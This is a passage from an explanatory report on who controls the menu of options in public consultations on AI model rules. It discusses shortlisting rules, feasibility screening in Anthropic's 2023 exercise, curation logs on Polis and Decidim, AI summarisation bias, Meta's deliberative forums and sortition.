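to the shortlist's score. The rule picks the list with the highest total whose cost is at most k times the budget. Each further proposal from the same person counts for so little that the rule always prefers to help whoever has the fewest. The median rule instead groups similar projects and keeps the most central one from each group.

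A shortlist is needlessly unrepresentative if another list, costing no more, would include at least as many proposals from everyone and more from someone. Rey and colleagues prove that the first two rules never produce such a shortlist, but that the median rule sometimes does, because it is based on the projects alone and not on who proposed them. Cities that thin out similar proposals face the same risk. Avoiding such shortlists is a weak requirement, however. If all projects cost the same, a list made up entirely of one person's proposals can meet it, because replacing any of them would leave that person with fewer.

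Strategic submission is harder to prevent. Suppose there is money for one project, and two people have each thought of only one project but would prefer the other's. If both submit, one project wins, and its proposer would have done better not to submit, because the other project would then have won. Rey and colleagues use this example to prove that no reasonable pair of rules for shortlisting and voting removes the incentive to withhold proposals. They call a pair reasonable if the shortlist is long enough to use up the budget, given enough proposals, and the final vote leaves no affordable project unfunded.

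In another of their examples, five people choose three projects of equal cost. All five would rank project X first, but only Ann has thought of it. If Ann submits X, it wins, and the other two places go to projects outside her top three. If she holds X back, the others each give the vote they would have cast for X to Ann's second or third choice, and both win. Ann gets two of her top three projects instead of one, but the group never hears of X.

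This works only if Ann can predict how the others will vote and cares more about the number of favourites funded than about X itself. In a large open process few individuals could manage it, though an organised group might. The nomination rule also does better than the other two against cautious people, who misreport only if it cannot backfire. If they can see all the other proposals first and the final vote meets some mild conditions, they gain nothing by misreporting under the nomination rule, but they sometimes do under the other two. So shortening the list saves voters' time but gives proposers more reason to be strategic.

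This model leaves out the preferences of whoever applies the shortlisting rule, so it can't show what happens when that person wants a particular result, as a mayor or an AI developer might.

### Statements that training could not produce

Moderators also screened proposals for feasibility in the 2023 exercise in which Americans wrote rules for a chatbot. Anthropic reports that they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" and "The AI should be up to date with all current events" as irrelevant. Training on written principles cannot give a model a way to contact the police or a supply of news.

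The claim was accurate, but it was about one training method. Anthropic could have built a reporting tool, much as Paris can pay running costs from another budget. The moderators also treated other statements more generously. Participants asked for an AI accessible to people with disabilities, which depends partly on the design of the product. The organisers turned this request into a rule about choosing the most accessible response. They could have turned the first statement into a rule about encouraging users to report crimes, although that is less than its author asked for.

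Such claims also go out of date. Developers now connect models to tools that search the web and send email, so both requests are technically possible. Whether a chatbot should report its users is now a question about privacy and safety, and the public has an obvious interest in voting on it.

"Infeasible" can mean at least four things, and different people could check each of them:

| Claim | Example of a proposed rule | Who could check it |
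|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Never make a factual mistake | Researchers who try to train it |
| Illegal | Reproduce any book on request | Independent lawyers, and finally a court |
| Unsafe | Always obey the user | Safety testers from outside the company |
| Unwelcome to the developer | Say when a rival's product is better | Nobody, so the developer has to admit it |

An outside team could test a claim that a proposed rule is impossible by training a small model on the rule and measuring what changes, if the developer gave it access. The result might not carry over to a larger model, and "impossible" often turns out to mean "only partly achievable" or "expensive". Whether a proposal is illegal depends on the country, and a court can take years to decide, as it did for the European petitioners whose registration was refused in 2014.

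Safety claims combine a factual question with a value judgement. Testers can estimate how often a rule would lead to harm, but they have no special authority on how much harm is acceptable. They may also need to see evidence that would be unsafe for the developer to publish.

The fourth claim is the hardest to deal with because a developer can present it as one of the other three. A company that doesn't want its chatbot to recommend rivals could say that the model can't compare products reliably, and this might be partly true.

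### Four remedies

Publishing the criteria in advance takes little effort and stops officials from inventing a reason to reject a proposal after they have seen it, but they can still write criteria that exclude what they dislike. It also doesn't guarantee suitable proposals. Paris publishes its criteria and still ruled 47% of proposals ineligible in 2024. A developer's criteria should at least separate the four meanings of "feasible", so that whoever refuses a proposal has to say which one applies.

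Outside reviewers are most useful for checking claims that a proposal is impossible, illegal or dangerous. The region around Paris has an admissibility committee of majority and opposition councillors and outside experts, according to Région Île-de-France's *Charte budget participatif écologique et solidaire*. The region also promises to tell rejected applicants why. Reviewers of model rules would need access to the developer's training methods, and the developer should not be able to dismiss them for disagreeing.

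Giving proposers a right to revise helps when proposals are vague or slightly out of scope, such as the 86 in Paris that needed to be more precise. Under Ville de Strasbourg's *Saison 3 le règlement*, staff can merge similar projects only if each proposer agrees. Revisions take staff time. One Paris district said its workshops produced much the same result as merging the proposals itself, and town halls generally didn't think workshops made projects more likely to succeed. For short statements about a chatbot, messaging the author with a suggested rewording would probably be enough.

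The last remedy is to put doubtful items on the ballot with a warning, such as "The developer believes that current training cannot do this, and the outside reviewer agrees". This suits rules that the developer can't yet carry out or doesn't want, because the vote then records how many people want them anyway. It would take little of voters' time. If 50 of the statements removed in 2023 had been sensible but untrainable, adding them to the 275 would have cut the average votes per statement from 139 to 118. The warning gives its author some influence over the vote, so the proposer should be able to add a reply of the same length.

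Voters can also be trusted with some unsafe proposals. In 2023 they rejected the organisers' own statement asking for an obedient AI. A developer could reasonably keep a rule off the ballot if it is clearly illegal or very dangerous and a reviewer confirms this. If the developer only dislikes a proposal, it should print its objection next to the proposal and let people vote. Otherwise nobody learns how many people disagree with the developer.

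## What can a published record of edits and deletions show?

Reasons for refusing a proposal are useful only if people can find them later. A curation log is a public record of how organisers admitted, merged, reworded or dropped each submission, and why. With a good log, an outsider can trace any submission to its place in the final text or to its rejection, and can trace a final rule back to the statements behind it.

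Each submission in the log needs a permanent identifier, because otherwise readers have to match statements by similar wording. The log should include the original wording, every later version, and who made each change and why. A role such as "moderator 3" is usually enough to identify who made a change. The log should also link merged submissions, since a merged statement otherwise looks like a deleted one, and include instructions for objecting.

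### Two statements about honest help

In the 2023 exercise in which Americans wrote rules for a chatbot, two similar statements were both kept: "The AI should work to help us with information in an honest manner" and "AI should assist users with their questions, providing thoughtful and truthful answers".

According to Anthropic, three researchers then looked separately for overlapping statements and settled their differences by consensus. They merged these two into one sentence, under which an AI should "assist users with questions and provide information", and do so in the "most thoughtful, truthful and honest manner". In Constitutional AI, a model uses each rule to compare two answers, so the researchers rewrote the sentence as an instruction for choosing between them. Rule 11 of the final 75 begins "Choose the response that best assists users with questions" and otherwise follows the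 merged sentence closely.

These edits were probably harmless, but each could have changed something. Nobody voted on the merged sentence. Suppose that 86% of each opinion group agreed with each original statement, which gives both a group-aware consensus of 0.74, just above the cut-off of 0.723. As few as 72% of each group might have agreed with both, so a rule that requires both could score as little as 0.52. The real figure is surely much higher, since people who want honesty also tend to want truth. But the researchers also merged three statements about the common good, peaceful dialogue and flourishing communities, which are less closely related. With the same 86% for each, the lower limit falls to 0.34.

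Merging statements also changes how much an idea counts. If training draws one rule at random for each comparison, two rules about honest help come up about twice as often as one. Anthropic merged statements partly to avoid this extra weight, since some participants may have repeated an idea only because Polis had not shown them the earlier version. The team was unsure whether keeping the duplicates would have represented majority opinion better.

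The template turns absolute requirements into relative ones. One statement said that the AI should never provide information unless it is very confident. The corresponding rule favours the answer "least likely to provide information without high confidence", even if both answers are guesses.

The meaning changes more clearly in another chain. A participant wrote "Never sexually harass", and the moderators expanded this to "The AI should never sexually harass users". The final rule favours the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users", so the test is now how users see the response. The phrase "least likely to be viewed as" may come from Anthropic's own rules, where it appears four times. Anthropic had considered a template that would have avoided these changes by asking for the response "most consistent with" a participant's unedited statement, but it chose the familiar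 style because it knew that style worked in training.

Some evidence suggests that wording matters. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected 185 rules and had a small model use each one to choose between two answers in 1,800 conversations for which people's preferences were known. Rules that described what an answer should do matched people's choices more often than rules about what it should avoid, with an odds ratio of 1.27, roughly the difference between 55% and 61%. After training, however, models did better on the rules about what to avoid. The study compared different rules, not two wordings of the same rule, so some of the difference may come from their subjects. Still, "The AI should not lie" seems to have become "Choose the response that is as truthful as possible", which changes a rule about what to avoid into one about what to do.

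### What others could check about the 2023 exercise

Anthropic released its raw and processed data, and the notebook (a file that combines code with its results) it used to produce the rules. OpenAI later released data from its own exercise. With Anthropic's files, anyone can recalculate the consensus scores, try another cut-off, or look for popular statements that have no counterpart among the rules.

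At least one group has reused the data. Kyrychenko and colleagues took the 20 participant statements with the most agreement and the 20 with the most disagreement. They left out the 75 finished rules because researchers had modified what participants wrote. They could make this choice only because both versions were published.

The 2024 paper describing the exercise falls short of a full log:

| Entry | What the 2024 paper provides |
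|---|---|
| Permanent identifier | None on the final rules |
| Original wording | Yes, for merged statements |
| Later wordings | The merged version and the final rule, in separate lists |
| Who made each change | The number of people and their organisations |
| Reason | General criteria and a few examples |
| Links between merged items | A list by theme, with one faulty entry |
| Way to object | A contact form for participants |

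The faulty entry is the diversity rule, a merged sentence about accepting people of all races, ages and religions. The source statements printed beside it are about asking users for clarification. They also appear in the next entry, where they belong, so this is almost certainly a copying error, but readers still can't trace the diversity rule to its sources from the paper. Because identifiers are missing, readers can connect "The AI should not lie" to the rule about being truthful only by its meaning. The list shows what the three researchers agreed on but omits their earlier disagreements, which would tell readers which merges were doubtful.

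### What Polis records

Gaps in the published record are partly due to the software. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) examined the exported data of 119 Polis consultations, each with at least 100 voters. The export gives each statement's author, submission time, votes and final status, but not when a moderator approved or rejected it. A statement's author isn't notified of the decision either. Moderators had made no decision on about one in six of the statements that participants submitted. Under strict moderation, these statements stay hidden, as rejected ones do.

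Organisers cannot edit a statement in Polis. To correct a typo, they have to reject the original and submit a new statement, and the export doesn't link the two. Gelauff looked for such replacements by comparing statements that organisers added midway with those that participants had written before and after. Nearly 10% closely resembled an earlier statement, and only 0.2% resembled a later one. Some matches may be coincidences, but the difference suggests that many were unrecorded replacements. Gelauff recommends that platforms record which earlier statements each statement derives from.

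Others can't reproduce the opinion groups from the exports either, because each update of the map starts from the previous one and the export keeps only the last. Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes and got the same number as Polis in 70 of 112 consultations, and more groups than Polis in most of the others. This matters for organisers who rely on group-aware consensus, which falls as the number of groups grows.

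Even an incomplete record can help show what kinds of statements moderators removed. Gelauff took 1,212 rejected statements that had already received at least ten votes and compared them with other statements from the same consultations. The rejected ones drew about 9 points less agreement and 7 points more passes, but not clearly more disagreement. Moderators therefore seem to have removed mainly statements that people found unclear, rather than ones they opposed. The test can't cover statements that moderators rejected before anyone saw them, where bias would be easiest to hide.

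Open code also helped. Gelauff found that between March 2025 and July 2026 a bug had switched off Polis's formula for choosing the next statement, so every statement had a roughly equal chance of being chosen. A log should therefore record the software version as well as the organisers' decisions.

### Decidim and the Conference on the Future of Europe

Decidim, an open-source platform for public participation, keeps much better records. Barcelona launched its version in 2016, and residents used it to help shape the city's programme for the following years, according to *Tracing common topics*, a website that analyses the city's open data on proposals.

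On Decidim, a participant who wants to change someone else's proposal submits an amendment. The platform notifies the author, who accepts or rejects it. If the author accepts, the platform updates the text, marks the proposal as amended and keeps the earlier versions for anyone to read. If the author refuses, the participant can turn the amendment into a separate proposal, provided the organiser has enabled that option. This is a remedy because both versions can then be among the options.

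Officials answer proposals on the same page and mark them as accepted, rejected or under evaluation. They can also write private notes, so the published answer may not be the whole discussion. Merging proposals can also hide who made them. Decidim Barcelona's technical documentation explains that the platform automatically credits a merged proposal to the organisation running it, and administrators have to run a separate task to restore the original authors. Until they do, residents' ideas appear under the council's name.

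The European Union used Decidim on a much larger scale for the Conference on the Future of Europe, a 2021–2022 consultation on the EU's priorities. Anyone could post an idea on the platform in any of the 24 official languages. Digidem Lab, which helped design it, counted more than 5 million visitors and almost 19,000 ideas. The Conference also included citizen panels and local events, and it ended with 49 proposals containing more than 320 measures, according to Democracy Technologies.

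The ideas were condensed a good deal before the measures were written. Kantar Public (2022), a research firm, grouped the contributions by topic and listed the ideas with the most endorsements and comments. A version history shows whether anyone changed an idea's text, but someone whose idea got little notice mainly wants to know whether it influenced any of the measures. Each measure would have to link to the ideas behind it to show that. There were about 59 ideas for every measure, so even complete links would show influence only roughly.

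The European Commission's current engagement platform makes each proposal's history available to software as well as to readers. The *Citizens' Engagement Platform API documentation* lists versions, amendments, authors and dates for each proposal, along with a "fingerprint", a short code computed from the text. Anyone who saved the code can detect a later alteration, even one missing from the version history.

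### Does anyone use these records?

People use published logs for research. *Tracing common topics* covers eight years of proposals in Barcelona, and in Paris the city's auditors could count the grounds for refusal because the city had kept its refusal messages. Cases in which an ordinary participant used a log to overturn a decision are much harder to find. That may mean few people read the logs, or that the logs give them no way to act on what they read. In a master's thesis on Decidim in Barcelona, Jofre (2025) found that users' experience fell short of the platform's democratic promises in several respects, but also found real advances.

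Organisers can also keep the most informative figures private. Decidim can calculate scores from 1 to 5 for each process, including one for responsiveness and one for traceability. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Democratic quality indicators*, administrators decide whether to publish these scores, so an organiser can withhold a poor one.

An organiser could easily test whether a log helps participants. They could send some authors, chosen at random, a link to the entry for their own statement, then compare them with authors who received no link on how many objected and how often the objections succeeded.

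### When a model does the sorting

Organisers increasingly use language models to group and summarise submissions, and a model can omit a view without anyone deciding to remove it. The largest test, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), had 18 models summarise opinions that Americans wrote on ten questions, with 300 people answering each question. Separate participants judged a sample of the summaries, and the study used their judgments to train a model that scored the rest from 0 to 1.

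To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked the writers whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. The summaries were worse at representing writers who said yes, by up to 0.08 on a question about tariffs and about 0.02 on one about how AI changes people's lives. They were also worse at representing opinions with unusual content, by an average of 0.03 and 0.04 on the two questions. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the gaps.

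The gaps are modest, since overall scores were around 0.6. The scoring model's ratings correlated with people's at only about 0.48, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. But a small average gap can hide the complete loss of a few views, and those views matter most for a menu. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) also conclude from earlier research that summaries often underrepresent minority views.

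The order of the opinions made no meaningful difference in the 2025 test, although the paper's introduction lists order bias among its findings. Summaries improved as the model received more opinions, up to about 100, and then stopped improving.

Losing one group's submissions can mean losing a whole subject. Spangher and colleagues found that companies commenting on US regulations wrote mainly about cost, law firms about legal authority and unions about safety, and that no single group raised every concern. When models wrote their own comments, 60% of their points were about procedure and fewer than 1% drew on personal experience. Only 16% of people's points were about procedure. If models favour the same kinds of points when they summarise, they are probably most likely to leave out personal experience.

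Linking every sentence of a summary to the submissions behind it would fix some of this. Readers could check whether anyone had made a given point and whether the summary had softened it. They could also find omissions, but only if the organiser published a list of the submissions that no sentence links to. If a summary of 1,000 submissions linked to 880 of them, one person could read the other 120 in an hour, at 30 seconds each, and add whatever was missing.

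The links can be wrong. A model might attach "the AI should refuse to help with abortion" to a sentence saying that participants wanted care with medical topics, and the submission would then count as covered. Staff can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample. If 10 of 100 sampled links are wrong, the rate is about 10%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. They should sample unusual submissions more heavily, because the 2025 test suggests that errors are more likely there.

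A log of automated sorting also needs the model's name and version, its instructions and any human corrections. When Kyrychenko and colleagues had a model recast their 185 rules into the "Choose the response that" form, 88.5% needed no changes. The other 21 or so needed correction, and an organiser who skipped the check would have passed those errors on to training.

### What a complete log still leaves out

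A published log lets readers see a decision but doesn't reverse it. Anthropic published its account of the 2023 exercise together with the results of the trained models, so an objection could influence only a later exercise. For an objection to affect the current exercise, organisers have to tell a statement's author about the decision while voting is still open, and someone other than the original moderator has to be able to restore the statement. This has to happen quickly, because a statement that returns to the pool late will collect few votes.

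The staff time needed to keep the record depends mostly on how moderators give their reasons. They removed or merged about 850 statements in 2023. Writing a sentence about each would take around 14 hours at a minute apiece, while choosing from a list of standard reasons would take less than four. A company training a large model could spare that time. In a consultation with millions of comments, staff could give reasons only for groups of similar submissions, and the log would have to show each submission's group.

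Publication can also reveal who wrote what. Anthropic identified participants only by random numbers, but anyone who knows how a colleague voted on ten or so statements could probably find that colleague's row in the voting table and see their other votes and any statements they wrote. Organisers can publish the statements separately from the votes, but then outsiders can't recalculate the opinion groups. A reasonable compromise is to publish the statements and edits, and give the full voting table only to researchers who agree not to identify people.

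A log also cannot contain an option that nobody was invited to submit. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compared how three governments asked the public about AI, and found that the mix of respondents varied a lot with the outreach and the design of the consultation. In Australia, individuals made up 36% of respondents and firms about 24%. Even a perfect record of those submissions would contain no information about people who never heard of the consultation. Organisers can partly make up for this by also recording whom they invited, through which channels, how many people responded, and which versions of the question they considered and dropped before submissions opened. For the 2023 prompt "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", the record would have included any alternative wordings the organisers considered.

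## Do balanced stakeholder panels keep the menu fair?

Organisers can also have people who disagree with one another check the menu before anyone votes on it. The best-known process of this kind is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the late 1980s. Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University has run more than 150 of these polls, according to *DeliberationBench* (2026).

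### How a deliberative poll works

A polling firm recruits a sample meant to resemble the population, and everyone in it answers a survey. The organisers then send them briefing material that explains each proposal and gives arguments for and against it. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups, usually over a weekend, and agree on questions for a panel of experts with competing views. At the end they answer the same survey again. A control group answers both surveys without taking part, so that researchers can subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

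The organisers draft the proposals and the arguments. An advisory committee, ideally with members from opposing interests, corrects errors, objects to slanted passages and often suggests the experts. The menu has to be final before the first survey because the two surveys can be compared only if they ask the same questions. Participants can therefore influence what the experts talk about, but not the options they vote on.

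South Korea used a poll of this kind in 2017 to decide whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The government let organisations for and against nuclear power strike names from the list of candidates for the nine-member committee that ran the process. The committee was supposed to be neutral, and the two camps supplied the arguments and speakers. The first three columns below come from the committee's surveys, and the last comes from *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026).

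| Survey | Resume | Halt | Undecided | Resume, among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% | 57.0% |
| After the study materials | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% | 59.3% |
| After a three-day meeting | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% | 59.2% |

Nearly all the undecided people chose a side, but the balance between the sides hardly changed. The government resumed construction. The committee had also asked about nuclear power in general, and 53% wanted the country to reduce it, while about 10% wanted to expand it. If the committee had asked only about the two reactors, the result would have looked like an endorsement of nuclear power. Some critics said it had exceeded its remit by asking the second question. The two camps could correct each other's arguments in detail, but the overall result still depended on which questions the committee asked.

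### Meta's forums

Meta has used deliberative polls since 2022, when it asked more than 6,000 people in 32 countries about bullying in virtual reality. In October 2023 it held a forum on the principles that should guide chatbots. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered 38 proposals, with another 1,108 in the control group.

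Meta chose the four countries. Its generative AI and governance teams set the topics with Stanford, according to Democracy Technologies, which observed the event. Meta says it develops the educational materials with Stanford and other outside experts. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials and provided many of the experts. So Meta helped choose the topics, and the committee checked how the materials presented them.

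Participants could vote to move on to the next item, and they wrote and ranked questions for the experts, but they could not add a proposal. They had four options for how often a chatbot should tell people that it is a bot: every response, every few questions, once at registration, or never. The most popular answer, once at registration, got between 39% and 49% in the four countries. Someone who thought a chatbot should say so whenever a user seems to have forgotten could not put that option to the others.

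The discussions changed opinions. In the United States, the average rating for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell from 5.11 to 4.15 out of 10. In the control group it fell from 5.14 to 4.77, so discussion and briefing account for about 0.6 of the 0.96-point drop. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) compared each person's rank on a question before and after, to see whether participants changed places relative to one another or simply moved together. Participants changed places more than the control group did on 97% of questions in the 2022 forum and 93% in 2023. This is good evidence that people reconsidered their views, although it can't show what they would have concluded from a different menu.

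In October 2024, nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey answered questions about AI agents in a forum. They consistently favoured options with transparency and user control, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*.

That finding recurs in every forum on AI, perhaps partly because of how the options were designed. In 2023, 34% of Americans supported using past conversations without telling the user, 75% supported it if the user knew, and 78% if the user could also delete the history. The briefing material listed drawbacks, but the wording of the options didn't include any trade-off for the extra safeguard, so it would be surprising if many people had turned it down.

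### The forum run with six companies

In November 2025 Stanford held a forum on AI agents with Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were more open to medical and financial uses if the agent had to ask for approval before finalising an action.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* names some of the reviewers of the briefing materials: the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology (a digital rights non-profit), and academics from two Indian institutions. They are credible and have no obvious reason to flatter the companies, but the list includes no trade union, consumer association or group that opposes AI agents altogether. Similarly, Meta's *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) describes the company's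 reviewers that year as experts in content moderation, virtual reality and freedom of expression. People chosen for their expertise can catch mistakes, but they have less reason than an opponent to look for omissions.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* explains that the organisation advised the companies, vetted the materials, and supplied findings from its Global Dialogues. This probably improved the materials, but it also meant one organisation's view of the subject counted several times.

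Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* gives the forum's guiding questions as how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Both questions assume that companies will build agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* promised that the forum would "improve product market fit", which is a reasonable aim for market research but a narrow one for a public debate. Stanford planned a second forum for 2026 with more companies.

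The options need not come from AI companies. Stanford's October 2025 poll on regulating AI took its proposals from a Colorado law on automated decisions, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. Elected legislators had already written those options, although this approach favors ideas that have found support in a legislature.

### Do the advantages hold up?

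In principle, a panel of opponents deals with most of the problems of open submission. Each side has the knowledge and the motive to catch the other's errors. Participants get few enough proposals to discuss, and outsiders can't flood the process with spam because they can't submit anything. The voting results are also more precise. Each proposal in Meta's forum received nearly 400 votes in the United States alone, compared with about 139 per statement in the 2023 chatbot exercise, which cuts the standard error from about 4 percentage points to a little over 2.

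The protection against spam seems secure. Coherence is another matter, as three of Meta's proposals about relationships with chatbots show. The figures are the shares in favour after the discussions:

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train chatbots to offer only friendly companionship, not romance | 78.2% | 77.8% | 76.6% | 72.8% |
| Let users, if informed, use chatbots in any way they like, including for romance | 37.7% | 37.2% | 37.2% | 36.6% |
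| Let users interact with chatbots in any way they desire within legal bounds, informed or not | 63.7% | 47.3% | 47.5% | 41.8% |

At least 42% of Brazilian participants must have supported both the first and third proposals, because the shares supporting each add up to 142%. The two proposals are very hard to follow together, and a company could cite either result.

The second and third proposals show how much wording still matters after a weekend of discussion. Apart from its legal limit, the third is more permissive than the second, because it also covers users who have not been informed. Yet it was more popular in all four countries, by 5 points in the United States and 26 in Brazil. The phrase "within legal bounds" may have reassured some people, but the more likely explanation is that only the second proposal mentions romance.

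Another proposal would let chatbots use "conversational tactics" to get users to express their deepest feelings, in order "to offer the greatest potential support", provided that users know. Majorities in all four countries backed it. The wording includes a benefit to the user but not the company's possible gain from longer conversations. A reviewer from a group campaigning against addictive design would probably have objected.

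Discussion can sometimes cancel out the effect of slanted wording. In an experiment by James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson, published in 2003, people read one of two articles about campaign finance, one stressing free speech and the other the influence of special interests. The articles changed readers' opinions. The effect persisted when people discussed the issue with others who had read the same article, but disappeared when readers of both articles talked to each other. Participants in a deliberative poll hear arguments from both sides but all vote on the same wording. Organisers could give half the sample a second wording, written by a critic of the first, and report both results.

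Balanced material also helps only if people absorb it. The briefing contained the answers to five factual questions about chatbots. After the event, 50% of American participants knew what a hallucination is, up from 34%, and 24% knew what kind of data language models learn from, up from 20%.

Finally, this method takes a lot of participants' time. The 2023 forum lasted about six hours over two days and came with a 50-page information pack, and only 39% of the people invited took part. AI agents don't yet look like a good replacement. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* reran the Korean poll with agents built from 498 participants' first survey answers, using six language models. With every model, most of the agents that chose a side after debating wanted to halt the reactors, whereas 59% of the real participants wanted to resume.

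### Positions that no invited group holds

Whoever commissions the process usually decides which groups count as stakeholders. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) places processes that only inform a company, with a remit the company chose, one level above the company deciding alone. A panel can be balanced within such a remit and still leave out most of the disagreement. Suppose a company invites one group that wants chatbots to remember more and another that wants them to remember less. They will probably produce a fair set of options about memory, but neither has much reason to ask whether children should have access to the chatbot.

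Whether adding more groups to a panel makes the menu fairer depends on what its members may do. If each member can strike out options and rejects a random 10% of them, five members leave about 59% of the original options and fifteen leave about 21%. Real objections overlap, so the loss would be smaller, but a larger panel whose members each have a veto still tends to produce a blander menu. If each member can instead insist on adding an option, a larger panel produces a wider menu.

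Citizens' assemblies bring together people chosen by lot for longer than a deliberative poll does. In 2004 the government of British Columbia asked an assembly of 160 citizens to recommend an electoral system, and confined them to the question of how votes become seats. With help from expert staff, the members worked out two alternatives in detail and chose one by 123 votes to 31. The sociologist Amy Lang, who observed the assembly and studied the experts' influence on its agenda, concluded in 2008 that limits on the agenda may be necessary if citizens are to deliberate well and reach a decision.

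Climate Assembly UK had the opposite difficulty. In 2020 its 108 members considered how the country should reach net zero emissions by 2050, a question that covers most of the economy. Stephen Elstub and colleagues studied the assembly through surveys and interviews, and found in 2021 that this breadth had reduced its influence. The organisers had split the members into groups to cover more topics, so officials doubted that the recommendations represented the whole assembly. The question also fixed the target date. Extinction Rebellion, the protest movement that had campaigned for a citizens' assembly, wanted net zero by 2025, but the assembly's remit did not include choosing an earlier target.

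For *Setting the agenda for climate assemblies*, Pfeffer (2024) interviewed 14 people who had organised, commissioned, advised or studied such assemblies. Those who mainly wanted to influence policy in the short term preferred narrow agendas that fit what governments can act on, while those who wanted to challenge existing policy preferred open ones. Only two of the 14 leaned mostly towards the second view. The study also can't measure the effect of either choice, because it relies on what the interviewees believe works. But it suggests that a narrow agenda is partly a political decision, even when organisers present it as practical. Pfeffer also cites earlier research that found economic and technical framings crowding out questions of justice.

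A developer's forum combines the drawbacks of both assemblies if it covers many subjects, but only in the terms that the company has set.

### Three changes that would open the menu

Participants could add options between the two days. In a country with 400 participants, 40 groups of ten could each write one on the first day. Everyone could vote on all 40 in about seven minutes, and the three or four most popular would go into the second day's discussion. The Stanford platform already lets participants draft, edit and rank questions, so the software would need little change. The new options would have no first-survey results to compare with and no vetted arguments, although the experts could discuss them in the plenary session. That seems acceptable, since a developer needs to know what people want more than how much their views changed. Letting citizens chosen by lot pick the topics beforehand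 would take more of the choice away from developers.

Organisers could also publish each objection to the draft, who made it and what the organisers changed. If the members could not agree on a fact, the organisers should note this in the briefing material. Germany's citizens' assembly on nutrition did something similar for its results by including minority statements in the final report. Publishing the objections would take little effort and would also show whether the panel contained real opponents, because a panel that never disagreed about a company's proposals probably had none.

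The third change is to let opponents nominate members. In South Korea the two camps could only strike out candidates, which works well for finding neutral administrators but removes anyone with strong views. For a panel that checks the menu, it would be better to let each camp appoint its own members. The Scottish climate assembly partly did this by having different political and social groups deliberate on its agenda. Somebody still has to decide who counts as an opponent, and a developer could pick mild ones. The developer could reduce that risk by reserving seats for groups that have publicly criticised its model rules, and by asking participants in each forum which groups were missing and inviting them to the next one.

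## Can a committee chosen by lot set the agenda?

A developer that picks a panel's members can pick mild critics, but a lottery removes that choice. However, sortition (choosing people by lot) usually involves more than one draw, and the organisers keep some influence at each step.

### How the lottery works

The organisers draw names at random from a list of everyone eligible, such as a population register, and send invitations, which most people decline or ignore. Niessen and Reuchamps (2019) warn in *Designing a Permanent Deliberative Citizens’ Assembly* that more than 90% may refuse, so organisers might write to 1,000 people to fill 25 to 50 places. The German city of Aachen wrote to 3,500 people in 2025 to fill 56 places, according to Mehr Demokratie's *When sortition becomes an institution*. People who accept give details such as their age, gender and education. The organisers then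 draw the members from these volunteers, using quotas to make the group resemble the population.

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 people invited have a degree, and that 20% of the graduates and 5% of the others accept, giving 80 graduates and 30 non-graduates. A plain draw for 25 places would pick about 18 graduates and 7 non-graduates. Quotas matching the population would reserve 10 places for graduates and 15 for non-graduates, so a graduate who volunteers would have a one in eight chance of a place and a non-graduate who volunteers would have a one in two chance. With these quotas, both groups have the same average chance of a place, 2.5%, when they are invited.

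Quotas correct only for the traits organisers ask about. The non-graduates who accept may trust institutions more than those who throw the letter away, and the 15 members will probably share that trust. This problem would be severe for an AI developer, since people who dislike AI companies may be the least likely to accept an invitation from one. An independent body could send the letters, and the reply form could ask how people feel about AI so that the quotas cover that too.

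### Separating the agenda from the decision

The Athenians filled their Council of 500 by lot, giving each of 139 districts seats in proportion to its population. The Council set the agenda and prepared decrees for the People's Assembly, but it couldn't pass laws. Bouricius (2013) notes in *Democracy Through Multi-Body Sortition* that Sparta also had an assembly, but the aristocracy controlled its agenda. Athens excluded women and slaves from citizenship, so its lottery covered only a minority of residents.

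Bouricius proposes a modern version called an Agenda Council. Its members, chosen by lot from people willing to serve, would only pick the topics for new laws. Groups of about a dozen volunteers would draft the laws. A panel of perhaps 150 people, also chosen by lot, would revise and combine the drafts. Finally, a jury of at least 400, drawn afresh for each law, would hear both sides and vote by secret ballot without a debate.

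Bouricius uses so many bodies because members of a single one could trade votes on one topic for votes on another, and a few persuasive members could carry an idea all the way into law. Someone who can only choose the topic has less to gain from pushing a pet subject, because other people will write the options and vote on them. An Agenda Council could still do harm by ignoring a subject, so Bouricius would let anyone force a topic onto the agenda with a petition. A separate Rules Council would set the number of signatures required, because the Agenda Council might set it too high to protect its own position. An Oversight Council would rule on complaints about biased staff and would probably hire and dismiss staff.

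This design is theoretical, and Bouricius suggests that governments start by adopting parts of it. East Belgium has tried something close to the Agenda Council.

### East Belgium's Citizens' Council

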